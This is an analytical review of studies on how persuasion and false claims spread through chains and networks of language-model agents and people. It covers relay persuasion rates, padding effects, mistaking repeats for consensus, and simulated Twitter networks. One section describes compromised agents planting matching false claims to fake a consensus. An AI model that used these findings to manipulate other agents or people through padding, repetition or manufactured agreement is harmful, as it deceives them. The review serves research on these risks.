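On debatable claims, one intermediary more than doubled the persuasion rate, from 10.9 to 23.5 per cent, and two almost tripled it. The rise with one intermediary is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the test used only a hundred claims.

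But the longer chains also change which agent addresses DeepSeek-R1. It reads Llama's argument in the direct test and one by Qwen or Hunyuan in the longer chains. By the formula above, the last speaker in the two-hop chain must have persuaded DeepSeek-R1 in at least 23.5 per cent of the cases in which that speaker argued for Llama's position, compared with 10.9 per cent for Llama itself. The gain may therefore come from a more persuasive last speaker rather than from relaying itself. Swapping the intermediaries, which changed who spoke last, also changed the rate by 9.5 percentage points, as one would expect if the last speaker mattered.

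A fairer test of relaying would compare each chain's persuasiveness with that of its last speaker arguing for the same position without having heard from Llama. The gain is still useful to the persuader, whatever its cause, because a source that argues badly can benefit from convincing a more persuasive intermediary.

There was no such benefit on the factual questions, where the rate stayed at 8.2 per cent for one, two and three hops, then fell to 5.7 per cent at four. The flat rate might mean that the relays worked perfectly, or that some of these answers had nothing to do with persuasion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents changed 37 per cent of their answers in one test after reconsidering them with no other agent involved, though this varied a lot between models.

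That figure doesn't apply directly to Zhao and colleagues' chains, because it includes every change of answer, whereas they counted only changes to option D. The background rate for DeepSeek-R1 would be much lower, probably no higher than about 5.7 per cent, the rate for the longest chain. But even a background rate of 5 per cent would account for more than half of an 8.2 per cent persuasion rate. Having DeepSeek-R1 answer twice without hearing any argument would measure the background rate.

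### Trust and wording

People may accept a claim from a friend that they would doubt if it came from a politician or an advertiser. In *Context and Identification in Persuasive Mass Communication*, Joyce and Harwood (2014) showed participants the same public-health-style message, presented as either a user-made viral video or a government announcement. The apparent origin affected persuasion indirectly, through what people thought of the message and how far they identified with its makers. The link between identification and persuasion is less certain, because researchers can't randomly assign people to identify with a message's makers. People may instead identify with the makers because the message persuaded them.

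Language models respond to a messenger's identity too. Li, Liu and Feng gave agents personas with different social traits and found that an agent's traits biased how other agents received its opinions. But a less trusted label does not always weaken a message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites earlier research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not reduce its effect. Trust also can't easily explain Zhao and colleagues' results, because their prompts identified previous speakers only as numbered participants.

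They propose instead that Llama restated the argument in wording closer to the receiver's own. This explanation fits their example poorly, because the source and the receiver were both Hunyuan, so passing the argument through Llama should have made the style less familiar. Similar wording may well help in general, since Hsu and colleagues' receivers were more likely to repeat an inherited stance when it came from the same model, but here it would have favoured the direct route.

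Llama may have helped by leaving out signs of doubt in the source's argument. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model in thinking mode sometimes writes a conflicted argument because its reasoning contradicts the answer it has to defend. An intermediary that accepts the answer can write a new argument for it without that conflict. The researchers did not test this explanation on the chains.

### Length and the bare conclusion

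An intermediary could also gain influence just by writing more. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length on direct persuasion, with Hunyuan as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver. Hunyuan's argument for a wrong answer to a factual question persuaded Qwen in 46.3 per cent of cases. When the message also included the reasoning Hunyuan had written beforehand, the rate rose to 65.8 per cent.

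The obvious interpretation is that Qwen found the reasoning convincing. To check, the researchers replaced the reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens (words or parts of words), with text of the same length that contained no reasoning. They also tried replacements with fixed numbers of tokens.

| Replacement for the reasoning | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Same length as the reasoning |
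|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless padding | 47.0% | 52.5% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 59.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 62.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% | 77.1% | 70.9% |

Meaningless padding of the same length as the reasoning added 16 points, compared with 19.5 for the reasoning. Repeating the conclusion added more than the reasoning did. Length clearly affected this receiver, whatever the extra text contained.

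The content of the reasoning still mattered. When the researchers inserted reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written about the same question, the persuasion rate fell to 32.4 per cent, well below the rate with no reasoning. Gemini's reasoning may have contradicted Hunyuan's argument. An intermediary that combines arguments from several sources could weaken them in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues then kept the total length at 362 tokens and varied how often the conclusion appeared in the padding. The rate was about 73 per cent whether the conclusion appeared once or ten times, and placing it at the beginning, middle or end made little difference. Repeating the conclusion therefore seems to add little once it has appeared in the extra text, and the gains from longer repetition in the table probably come from length.

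This is the best evidence here that selecting one point can strengthen a message. An agent that reduces a page of reasoning to one confident sentence may be just as persuasive as the full page, despite dropping nearly all of its content. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents also tended to select the stronger arguments. But Zhao and colleagues' single sentence appeared alongside padding and Hunyuan's ordinary argument, so the result doesn't show that a conclusion persuades by itself. Stances passed on without reasons had little effect in the recall experiment.

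In one case, the researchers also examined Qwen's *attention*, the weight a model gives each token while producing an answer. In the final layer, each token of the conclusion received about 0.63 per cent of the attention, compared with 0.03 per cent for each token of the explanation. When the researchers hid the conclusion's key tokens, Qwen no longer gave the wrong answer. They warn that attention weights are not evidence of cause, and that hiding those tokens may simply have removed the letter of the answer Qwen was being urged to choose.

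All these substitutions involved one small receiver, Qwen, which had to reply with a single letter. A long run of padding tokens is also unusual input and may have confused Qwen instead of making the argument seem more thorough. In the study's wider comparisons, receivers that reasoned before answering were generally harder to persuade, so a current reasoning model might be less sensitive to padding.

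Whether a relay benefits from length depends on the intermediary. Carlson's participants wrote very short messages, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen texts. Extra words are less likely to sway people if they contain no information. Across the 15 combinations tested in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, attitudes tended to change more where participants reported learning more (correlation 0.87). An agent that pads a message could therefore make it more persuasive to another agent but not to a person.

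## How repeats of one source come to look like independent agreement

A claim often reaches someone through several intermediaries at once. If none of them says where it came from, the receiver can't tell four witnesses from one witness quoted four times. The receiver is missing the claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. Intermediaries can drop this record even when they copy every word of the claim correctly.

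### One witness counted four times

Ben has heard a rumour that the council has already decided to close the high street. He thinks it is as likely to be true as false, so his odds are 1 to 1. Then Dan, who cleans the council offices, tells Ben he has seen the signed order. Ben thinks Dan is three times as likely to say this if the rumour is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, Ben's odds triple to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

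Over the next day, Anna and two other friends tell Ben the same thing. If he treats them as three more independent witnesses, each as reliable as Dan, he triples his odds three times and ends up at 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. But all three heard it from Dan and would have repeated it whether he was right or wrong. Their messages are equally likely in both cases, so they should leave Ben's odds at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

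A relay does add evidence if the intermediary checks the claim. Suppose Anna rings the council first and passes on Dan's story 90 per cent of the time when it is true but only 45 per cent of the time when it is false. Her message is twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false, so Ben's odds that it is true double from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. To judge how much her message should change his opinion, Ben has to know how often she would pass on a false story.

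If Ben doesn't know whether his four informants are independent, their unanimity should make him a little suspicious. Suppose a real witness would confirm the story 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false, the same three-to-one ratio. Four separate witnesses would all confirm a true story only 13 per cent of the time, because usually at least one would have missed the order, whereas four people repeating one witness would all confirm it 60 per cent of the time. The table shows what Ben should believe after all four have confirmed the story.

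| Ben's initial confidence that the four are separate witnesses | Probability that the story is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 100% | 98.8% |

Even a 10 per cent doubt about provenance cuts the odds from 81 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) cites a study of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80 per cent of them relied on a single person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done any relevant research.

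### Whether people notice a shared source

Agreement is persuasive. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading social media posts about them, and almost all moved their beliefs towards the consensus.

Yousif and colleagues tested whether it matters if the people who agree have separate sources. They ran five online experiments, each with 240 Americans in three groups of 80. In the first experiment, two groups read four invented news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it wouldn't. The four hopeful articles each cited a different expert in one group's version and all cited the same expert in the other's. The third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

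The table gives the gain in points over the group that read one article on each side.

| Subject | Gain when the four articles cited four sources | Gain when they all cited one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Swedish tax policy, in student essays | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after a question about the sources | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, among people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
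| A bear on a school campus | 23 | 4 |

After reading four articles about Japan's economy, people's agreement rose almost as much if the articles all featured the same expert as if they featured four different experts. Readers had noticed the names, since they could pick the experts out of a list well above chance. The pattern was the same among readers who made no mistakes.

Journalists might quote only experts they have checked, and it would then be reasonable to trust an expert quoted by four of them. This explanation is less plausible for the student essays, since students could hardly have verified the claims. Every essay in favour of the tax also contained the same six facts, so reading more of them added no information, yet the result was nearly the same with these essays.

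People in these experiments may have counted the repeats as additional independent sources, but the results don't show that they did. They may instead have ignored the number of sources and found an argument more convincing simply because they had read it four times. Either mistake helps a persuader who can get one argument repeated.

People may have discounted the shared source slightly. In the first three experiments, the shared source produced gains 2, 1 and 3 points smaller than separate sources did. None of these differences was significant. They average 2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, calculated from the published test results. The true discount could therefore be about 5 points, out of an average gain of about 14.

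In the fourth experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources would be more believable than a shared one. Yousif and colleagues conclude that even these people fell for the illusion, because the shared source still raised their agreement by 14 points. But separate sources raised it by 20 points, and each group included only about 40 of these people. With so few, the 6-point difference is compatible with their not discounting the shared source at all, or with their discounting it by about 15 points.

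However, readers gave the repeats little weight when four articles all relied on one student who said there was a bear on campus. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion of consensus is strongest for things that are hard to know. Another possible reason is that four economists are less independent than four eyewitnesses, since they probably study the same published figures. That might justify giving four economists little more credit than one, but it doesn't justify trusting one economist more because he appears in four articles.

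### When people know exactly how the reports overlap

Newspaper readers have to guess how much of an article comes from its source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, told their participants how the information they received was produced. The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, had to estimate a hidden number and earned more the closer they came. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and messages from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. Participants had to pass a test on this setup before they could start.

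In one task, the hidden number was 10 and the computers' estimates were 12 (from computer A), 9, 10 and 0. The second group saw A's estimate unchanged and each of the others averaged with it, so their four messages were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. A careful participant could undo the averaging (2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9), recover all four estimates and average them to get 7.75. Someone who averaged the four messages instead would get 9.88. This shortcut gives A 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent, because A accounts for all of one message and half of each of the others.

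The median answer was 8 in the group that saw the separate estimates and 9.1 in the one that saw the overlapping messages. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, each time in the direction expected if people double count.

Enke and Zimmermann describe the error with this formula:

belief = average of all four estimates + ⅜ × χ × (A's estimate − average of the other three).

χ is 0 for someone who corrects fully for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that, under the standard payments, the median χ was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate estimates. Few people were near the median, because most either corrected almost completely or hardly at all.

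In the example, the shortcut happened to give the better answer, since 9.88 is closer to 10 than 7.75 is. A's estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, so double counting made the results vary more but did not bias them on average. But a persuader who controlled A's reports would always have two and a half times the influence that one source in four should have.

Participants with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test double counted less. Effort made little difference. Tripling the payments led people to spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce double counting, and participants who ignored the overlap did not spend less time reading the instructions than the others.

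The error disappeared when the problem was simplified to two computers and one intermediary, although this version was very easy because the intermediary's message was already the right answer. When the researchers kept two computers but sent more messages based on the computers' estimates, χ rose by 0.34. The right answer was still among the messages, so harder arithmetic can't explain the rise. People seem to have had trouble noticing the overlap among so many numbers.

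Drawing attention to the overlap also helped. In another version, each participant did five tasks with overlapping messages and five with separate estimates, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they were facing. This reduced χ by 0.25, and most participants gave the right answer. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do had a similar effect.

Yousif and colleagues had less success when they asked people to identify the cited experts before giving an opinion. Remembering an expert's name may be less useful than seeing how each message depends on that expert. The two studies also differed in that the Bonn participants were looking for a right answer and could earn money by finding it.

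These findings concern people who had the messages' provenance and failed to use it. Without it, even the most careful participant could not have recovered the four separate estimates from 10.5, 11 and 6. Knowing that each message was an average that included A's estimate would not have been enough, because three numbers are too few to determine four unknowns.

### What a receiver can learn from distant messages

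A receiver who doesn't know where a message came from also doesn't know how many times it has been relayed. *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth of social networks* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022) gives the example of a tweet inviting people to watch a "street style shooting" at Oxford Circus in London. The tweet was about filming a commercial, but within minutes people were warning one another of gunfire.

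In their mathematical model, a claim is either true or false, and each retelling can flip it. The chance of a flip may be higher in one direction. Suppose the messages are about whether a bridge is safe. Each retelling turns "safe" into "unsafe" 10 per cent of the time and "unsafe" into "safe" 3 per cent of the time, rates that Jackson and colleagues use in one of their simulations. If the bridge is safe, the chance that a surviving message says so after *t* steps is

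(0.03 + 0.10 × 0.87^*t*) / 0.13,

where 0.87 is 1 minus the two error rates. The source's own observation counts as the first step.

| Steps | Messages saying "unsafe" if the bridge is safe | Messages saying "unsafe" if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 97% |
| 7 | 48% | 86% |
| 8 | 52% | 84% |
| 20 | 72% | 78% |

From the eighth step onwards, most messages say "unsafe" whether or not the bridge is safe. Someone who follows the majority will therefore learn nothing about the bridge from these messages, even if they collect more from the same distance. As in Griffiths and Kalish's model, messages at the end of a long chain reflect the people who relayed them more than the original source.

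A receiver who knew both error rates and the exact number of steps could still learn about the bridge, because enough separate chains would show whether 78 or 72 per cent of messages were "unsafe". But if "unsafe" turned into "safe" 4 per cent of the time instead of 3, an unsafe bridge would produce "unsafe" messages about 73 per cent of the time after 20 steps, almost the same as a safe bridge at the original rates. Jackson and colleagues showed in another paper that slight uncertainty about the error rates severely limits what anyone can learn from a distant source, however many chains they hear from.

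One proposed remedy is to limit how far messages travel. In an example network, each person hears from three others, over four levels, and each retelling has a 15 per cent chance of making a true message false. The receiver gets 58 correct messages and 63 incorrect ones. Most come from the 81 people furthest away, whose messages are correct on arrival only 44 per cent of the time. Blocking those messages leaves 22 correct and 18 incorrect, so the majority is right.

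A platform that can't track a message's path, perhaps because it encrypts messages, can limit how many people each user forwards to, as WhatsApp did when it introduced a limit of five. The number of distant sources then grows more slowly, so nearby ones make up a larger share. When each person in the illustrated network hears from only two others, the receiver gets 19 correct messages and 12 incorrect ones. This seems to be a lucky draw, because the model's probabilities give an average of about 16 correct and 15 incorrect for a network of that size.

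Both limits appeal largely because nobody has to decide what is true. But they reduce the total information people receive. They are also unnecessary in the model if errors are equally likely in both directions, because the majority then tends to be right at any distance.

Jackson and colleagues left out the possibility that one message reaches the same person by several routes. Their model therefore explains why the majority view among reports becomes less reliable as messages pass through more people, but not why Dan's story looked like four separate reports. Limits on forwarding would probably reduce such repeats too, though the model can't be used to estimate by how much.

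### Whether language models mistake repeats for agreement

Language models don't simply add up everything they read. In the Taiwanese recall experiment, extra comments did not increase the shift. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, repeating a conclusion in a message of fixed length did not help the persuader. But neither experiment had several agents relay the same source to one receiver.

Jamshidi (2026) proposes in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* that false claims gain credibility among agents through repeated exposure. Six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In each round, they could read neighbouring agents' answers from the previous round. In some runs, one or two compromised agents inserted false claims.

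The paper combines this experiment with a mathematical model. In the model, the probability that one agent adopts another's claim is

σ(β₁ × confidence − β₂ × disagreement + β₃ × structural influence),

where σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1 and the β values set the weight of each factor. Confidence is the sender's, disagreement is the difference in meaning between the two agents' answers, and structural influence depends on their positions in the network.

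The formula has no term for how often an agent has met a claim. Repetition matters only because each round and each neighbour gives the agent another chance to adopt the claim. If each chance were 20 per cent and independent of the others, the probability of adoption after four chances would be 59 per cent. That figure would be the same for four copies of one claim as for four separate findings, so the formula can't be used to test whether language models tell them apart.

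"Adoption" also has a narrow meaning in the algorithm. The program uses the probability to decide at random whether one agent's answer goes into the text that another agent will read next. The receiving agent may still reject the answer. Jamshidi adds up these probabilities to calculate a "reproduction number", which is supposed to show whether false claims keep spreading, much as in an epidemic. The number describes the simulated links between agents, not how many agents a false claim convinced.

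The share of false claims in the agents' answers is closer to a measurement. Without a defence, it was 8.2 per cent after one round, 11.8 per cent after five and 16.1 per cent after ten. Under attack, it was 9.1 per cent when the agents formed a ring and 12.6 per cent when every agent could read every other agent. Repeated exposure could explain both patterns, but agents also read more false claims in longer runs and denser networks, which could explain them too. But when one compromised agent planted claims, the rate at which others adopted false ones fell from 18.3 per cent in the first round to 15.0 per cent in the second.

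Even these figures call for caution because the paper's tables conflict. Accuracy under the attack with two compromised agents is 90.3 per cent in one table and 81.7 per cent in another. Jamshidi reports 31,608 agent outputs in total, but six agents answering 1,317 questions over five rounds would produce 39,510 in a single run. The paper describes 100 runs of each set-up.

Two compromised agents made matching false claims to create a false consensus, but they did less damage than one agent acting alone. The average share of false claims was a little under 10 per cent with two agents and 12.8 per cent with one. The opposite would be expected if apparent agreement were especially persuasive to language models. However, the single agent inserted 2,720 false claims and the pair only 2,185, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of voices from that of the number of claims.

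A better test would keep the claims the same and vary only how many agents state them and what the receiver knows about their sources. Enke and Zimmermann's task would also suit language models. An agent that receives the messages 12, 10.5, 11 and 6 and an explanation of how they overlap should answer 7.75. An answer near 9.88 would show that it had counted A's estimate more than once.

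## Direct and relayed exposure compared in networks of AI agents

An agent in a network can read a persuader's post, several neighbours' versions of it and an argument for the other side in one round of discussion. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated 4,400 such discussions and tried to separate the influence of the original posts from that of the relays. When two persuaders competed, agents that saw more of one persuader's posts tended to move towards that persuader. The estimates for relays are much less certain. Depending on the statistical controls, a relay appears to have had either about as much influence as an original post or only a few per cent as much.

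### How the simulation works

The researchers took five networks of 18 to 42 accounts from an archive of Twitter data. They kept only the record of who followed whom. Each account became an agent, and all the agents in a run used the same model: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In half the runs, one agent, the persuader, was told to convince the others of a policy statement, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections". It had the account with the most followers. In the other half, a second persuader some distance away argued the opposite. There were 55 statements on 11 topics. Running every combination of set-up, network, model and statement twice gives 2 × 5 × 4 × 55 × 2 = 4,400 runs.

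Each run had ten rounds, and each round had three main steps:

1. The persuaders posted or commented.
2. The other agents read their feeds and could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing, among other actions. They all saw the network as it stood at the start of this step, so they couldn't respond to one another until the next round.
3. Each of these agents said how far it agreed with the statement, choosing from seven options. The researchers used the probabilities of the seven answers to calculate a stance from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

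Posts by accounts the agent followed always qualified for its feed, and any other post had a 30 per cent chance of qualifying. The program ranked the qualifying posts and showed the top ten, or all of them if there were fewer, with up to ten recent replies or reposts under each.

An agent's starting stance depended on its distance from the persuaders in the network. With one persuader, the closest agent started at 0.9 and the furthest at 0.1. With two, each agent started closer to the nearer persuader's view, and agents equally close to both started at 0.5.

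### What one more exposure goes with

The researchers counted an exposure as direct when a persuader's own content reached the receiver in one hop. They counted it as "peer-mediated", or relayed, when content that began with a persuader arrived through another ordinary agent, but only if that agent currently sided with that persuader.

They then fitted this equation to the results for every agent in every round:

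change in stance = constant + sum of (coefficient × number of exposures) over all channels + error.

With two persuaders there are four channels, one direct and one relayed for each persuader. A channel's coefficient is the average difference in stance change associated with one more exposure through that channel, with the other three exposure counts held fixed. The constant is the predicted stance change for an agent with no exposures, and the error is the difference between the actual and predicted change.

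The table gives the coefficients in thousandths of the stance scale. Positive numbers mean movement towards the statement.

| Exposure (two persuaders) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, from the supporter of the statement | +5.5 | +4.2 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Direct, from the opponent | -6.9 | -5.5 | -3.7 | -5.0 |
| Relayed, from the supporter | -0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
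| Relayed, from the opponent | -1.7 | -2.2 | -0.4 | -5.3 |

Suppose a GPT-4o agent sees five posts by the supporter, three by the opponent and one relay of the opponent's content. The equation predicts a change of 5 × 5.5 - 3 × 6.9 - 1 × 1.7 = 5.1 thousandths, plus the constant. This change is small, but agents saw about 50 posts from each persuader during a run. Over that many posts, direct exposure is associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent, depending on the model.

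These totals are sums of small changes, not observed shifts. They are in opposite directions and largely cancel. Adding up the changes also assumes that each one lasts, but the researchers showed agents their feeds again when asking for their stance, so some of the measured change could be a reaction to the posts they were seeing at the time.

The opponent's relays added up to a shift of 0.015 to 0.053 over a run. The supporter's relays had a significant positive coefficient for only two of the four models.

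On Gemini 2.5 Pro, one relayed message from the opponent was associated with slightly more opinion change than one of the opponent's own posts. The total for relays was still much smaller because there were fewer of them. If that total was at most 0.053, at 0.0053 per relay, the average agent saw no more than about ten relays. If the per-relay coefficient reflects real influence, a persuader on this model would gain a good deal from getting more agents to relay its posts.

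### How much the relay estimate depends on the controls

The researchers did not randomly assign what each agent saw, so they call the coefficients associations, not causal effects. As they added more controls to test these associations, the coefficients for direct exposure kept their signs and remained highly significant on all four models. They also had the expected signs in each of the 11 topics.

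The relay coefficients changed much more. The next table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows one relay from the opponent as a percentage of one direct exposure to the opponent. Each row adds controls to those in the row above.

| Controls | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% | 11% | 106% |
| Receiver and round | 16% | 35% | 16% | 105% |
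| Network and topic | 3% | 6% | 8% | 68% |
| Receiver's previous stance | 58% | 105% | 43% | 97% |

With controls for network and topic, the opponent's relays no longer had a significant effect. When the receiver's previous stance was added as a control, the effect became significant again on all four models, and on two of them a relay had about as much effect as an original post. The paper's description of relays as a much weaker channel therefore holds for most of the analyses but not for the one with the most controls.

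The researchers think that controlling only for network and topic hides a real effect. Agents with extreme stances tend to drift back towards the middle. An agent that sees many of the opponent's relays probably disagrees with the statement already, so this drift moves it towards agreement while the relays move it towards disagreement. Comparing agents with the same previous stance removes the effect of the drift.

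But the relay coefficient could be negative even if relays had no effect, because a relay counts only if the agent passing it on agrees with the persuader. Suppose that agents ignore relays and move a tenth of the way towards their model's default opinion in each round. If the default is 0.3 on one statement and 0.7 on another, an agent at 0.5 moves to 0.48 on the first and 0.52 on the second. Its neighbours have also been drifting towards disagreement on the first statement, so it sees four relays that count as the opponent's, compared with none on the second. The change in opinion is 0.04 lower with four relays, so the regression would give a coefficient of -0.01 per relay, even though the agent started the round at 0.5 in both cases.

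Controlling for the topic does not solve this, because statements on one topic can support opposing positions. For example, the immigration statements include both a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and an end to birthright citizenship, and a model that favours one probably opposes the other. The researchers measured each model's default opinion on all 55 statements before the simulations, so they could control for it directly.

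Their data also contain something close to an experiment, because each of a persuader's posts had a 30 per cent chance of qualifying for the feed of any agent that did not follow the persuader. Comparing agents for whom a post qualified with similar agents for whom it did not would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of direct exposure. Posts by ordinary agents were selected in the same random way, so the same comparison could help estimate the effect of some relayed messages.

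The two-persuader runs contain about 154,000 combinations of agent and round for each model, so even a very small coefficient can be statistically significant. Each set-up ran only twice, with different random seeds, which is too few runs to show how much a single discussion varies by chance. This is less of a problem for the coefficients, which average over 55 statements, but they all come from the same five networks.

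### Why stances moved with one persuader

With a single persuader, the coefficients for both direct and relayed exposure were close to zero, and their signs differed between models. But in the four sparser networks, about 69 to 83 per cent of agents, depending on the model, ended at least 0.10 closer to the persuader than they started.

Part of the explanation may be that exposure hardly varied. The persuader had the most followers and posted every round. If every agent saw exactly five of its posts in each round, the regression couldn't separate their effect from the constant, however strong it was. With two persuaders, the balance between them differs from one feed to another, so the regression can estimate the effect of that balance.

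The relationship between exposure and acceptance may also be nonlinear. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a claim, such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, and measured the probability that they would accept it too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, rising steeply around a threshold and then levelling off. For a plausible claim, the threshold was about three peers if they were experts and more than nine if they were unreliable. If the steep part of the curve lies between two and four peers, one more accepting peer makes almost no difference to agents that already have five to eight, even though hardly any of these agents would have accepted the claim with no accepting peers.

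Banerjee and Moghaddas used two small models and gave agents only a count of peers, without any arguments, so their curve can't be applied directly to the Twitter networks. But it shows how strong influence can produce a near-zero coefficient.

Starting stances could also make exposure look less effective than it is. Agents near the persuader saw more of its posts but started with higher stances, so they had less room to rise. Once the researchers controlled for previous stance, all eight coefficients for the single persuader were positive, although none exceeded 0.0009.

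The program itself may instead have raised the scores. It converted each agent's stance from a number into words for the agent's instructions, and later converted the agent's answers back into numbers. In the one-persuader runs, these two conversions do not match.

| Starting stance | What the program tells the agent | Score if the agent simply repeats this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | It has no strong opinion yet | 0.50 |
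| 0.4 | It is starting to lean towards agreeing | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | It somewhat agrees | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | It strongly agrees | 1.00 |

An agent could appear to move up to 0.4 towards the persuader without reading any posts. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this inflated the results. If the researchers measured change from the assigned starting stance, their figures include this false rise. They also asked agents for their stance before the first round, and measuring from that answer would remove the initial jump. But according to the main text, the instructions followed the agent's current stance, which could keep pushing it upwards. For example, an agent that answered "neutral" would score 0.5, and the program would then tell it that it somewhat agreed.

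The two conversions do match in the runs with two persuaders, so this problem does not affect the coefficients in the first table.

A small follow-up on four statements suggests that much of the change in stance happened early. With one persuader, the average stance of the two GPT models rose by only about 0.05 between the first round and the tenth. A mismatch in the conversions could explain this, but so could a persuader whose first post caused most of the change. The paired discussions that Brockers and colleagues studied also settled early. Some agents in them failed to hold their assigned opinion even before the discussion began, and one model drifted towards agreement on some subjects however the researchers framed the statement.

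A matched set of runs with no persuader would help to settle this. Without it, nobody can calculate how much opinion shift the single persuader induced. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) provides other evidence that one-sided exposure can have an effect. In that study, neutral agents' opinions shifted more as the researchers increased the agents' exposure to persistently biased agents.

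### Dense networks

In four of the five Twitter networks, between 10 and 26 per cent of all possible follower links existed. In the fifth, which had 30 accounts, 65 per cent did. The table shows the percentage of agents whose stance rose by at least 0.10 over a run.

| Model | One persuader, sparser networks | One persuader, dense network | Two persuaders, sparser networks | Two persuaders, dense network |
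|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 22% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 37% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 31% | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 52% | 55% | 68% |

The researchers suggest that in a dense network, messages from other agents overwhelm those of a lone persuader. They think that when there are two persuaders, density reinforces whichever side takes the lead.

A simpler explanation for the one-persuader result is that nearly all the agents in the dense network started out somewhat or strongly in agreement, so many had little room to rise by another 0.10. An agent that began at 0.9 would have had to end at the top of the scale. The two-persuader result is harder to dismiss, but it compares one dense network with four others that differ from it in more than density.

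In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) varied network density on its own. Simulated agents met in pairs, and each tried to choose the same word as its partner from two options. The agents followed tables of probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models, which made it possible to simulate thousands of agents. With four neighbours per agent, the QwQ-32B agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree on a word as when any agent could meet any other. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Two other models behaved similarly, but Llama showed no consistent pattern.

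This is better evidence that density speeds up agreement. It doesn't explain why more agents in the dense Twitter network moved towards the supporter, since the agents could have agreed on either side.

### What competition changes

Average stances generally moved away from the model's default opinion and towards the persuader when there was one persuader, but ended much closer to the default when there were two. The share of GPT-4o agents that finished on the opposing side rose from 4.5 to 25.5 per cent.

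Perhaps the two persuaders' arguments roughly cancel, so the models' default opinions determine the final stances. Differences between topics support this. Starting stances depended only on the network, so they were the same for every topic, yet stances on climate and economic policy consistently ended higher than those on cultural and social norms. The models' default opinions follow a similar order. This order could also arise if one side had better arguments on some topics, which would be hard to distinguish from a default because the same model wrote and judged the arguments.

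Groups without two dedicated persuaders also tend to return to the underlying model's default answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents with different evidence and stances discussed an issue, and the final majority generally matched that answer in 65 to 76 per cent of cases. Pressure to agree may strengthen this tendency. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) attributes biased group decisions to individual bias combined with conformity, and finds that mixing different agents reduces such decisions.

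The Twitter-network researchers tested whether the outcome depended on an argument's content or on the persuader's position in the network. In 32 further runs, they negated the opening statement but left every agent in its place. With two persuaders, this shifted the average change between the first and last rounds from +0.043 to -0.085 for GPT-4o and from +0.093 to -0.141 for GPT-4.1. They conclude that content determines the direction of the change.

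That conclusion depends on which statement the agents were rating, which is unclear from the description of the test. If they were still rating the original statement, they followed the persuader with the most followers to whichever side it took, so position in the network may have mattered a great deal. If they were rating the negated statement, they moved away from that persuader and towards the view they had favoured before.

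The researchers also warn that a second persuader can produce a "tug of war" instead of balance. With two persuaders, they classified 58 per cent of GPT-4o agents this way, about three times the share with one. But an agent only had to start near neutral, change direction at least twice and move by a total of 0.10 over ten rounds, so one that shifted back and forth by 0.01 a round would qualify. The two-persuader runs also had more agents that started near neutral, because of how the researchers assigned the starting stances.

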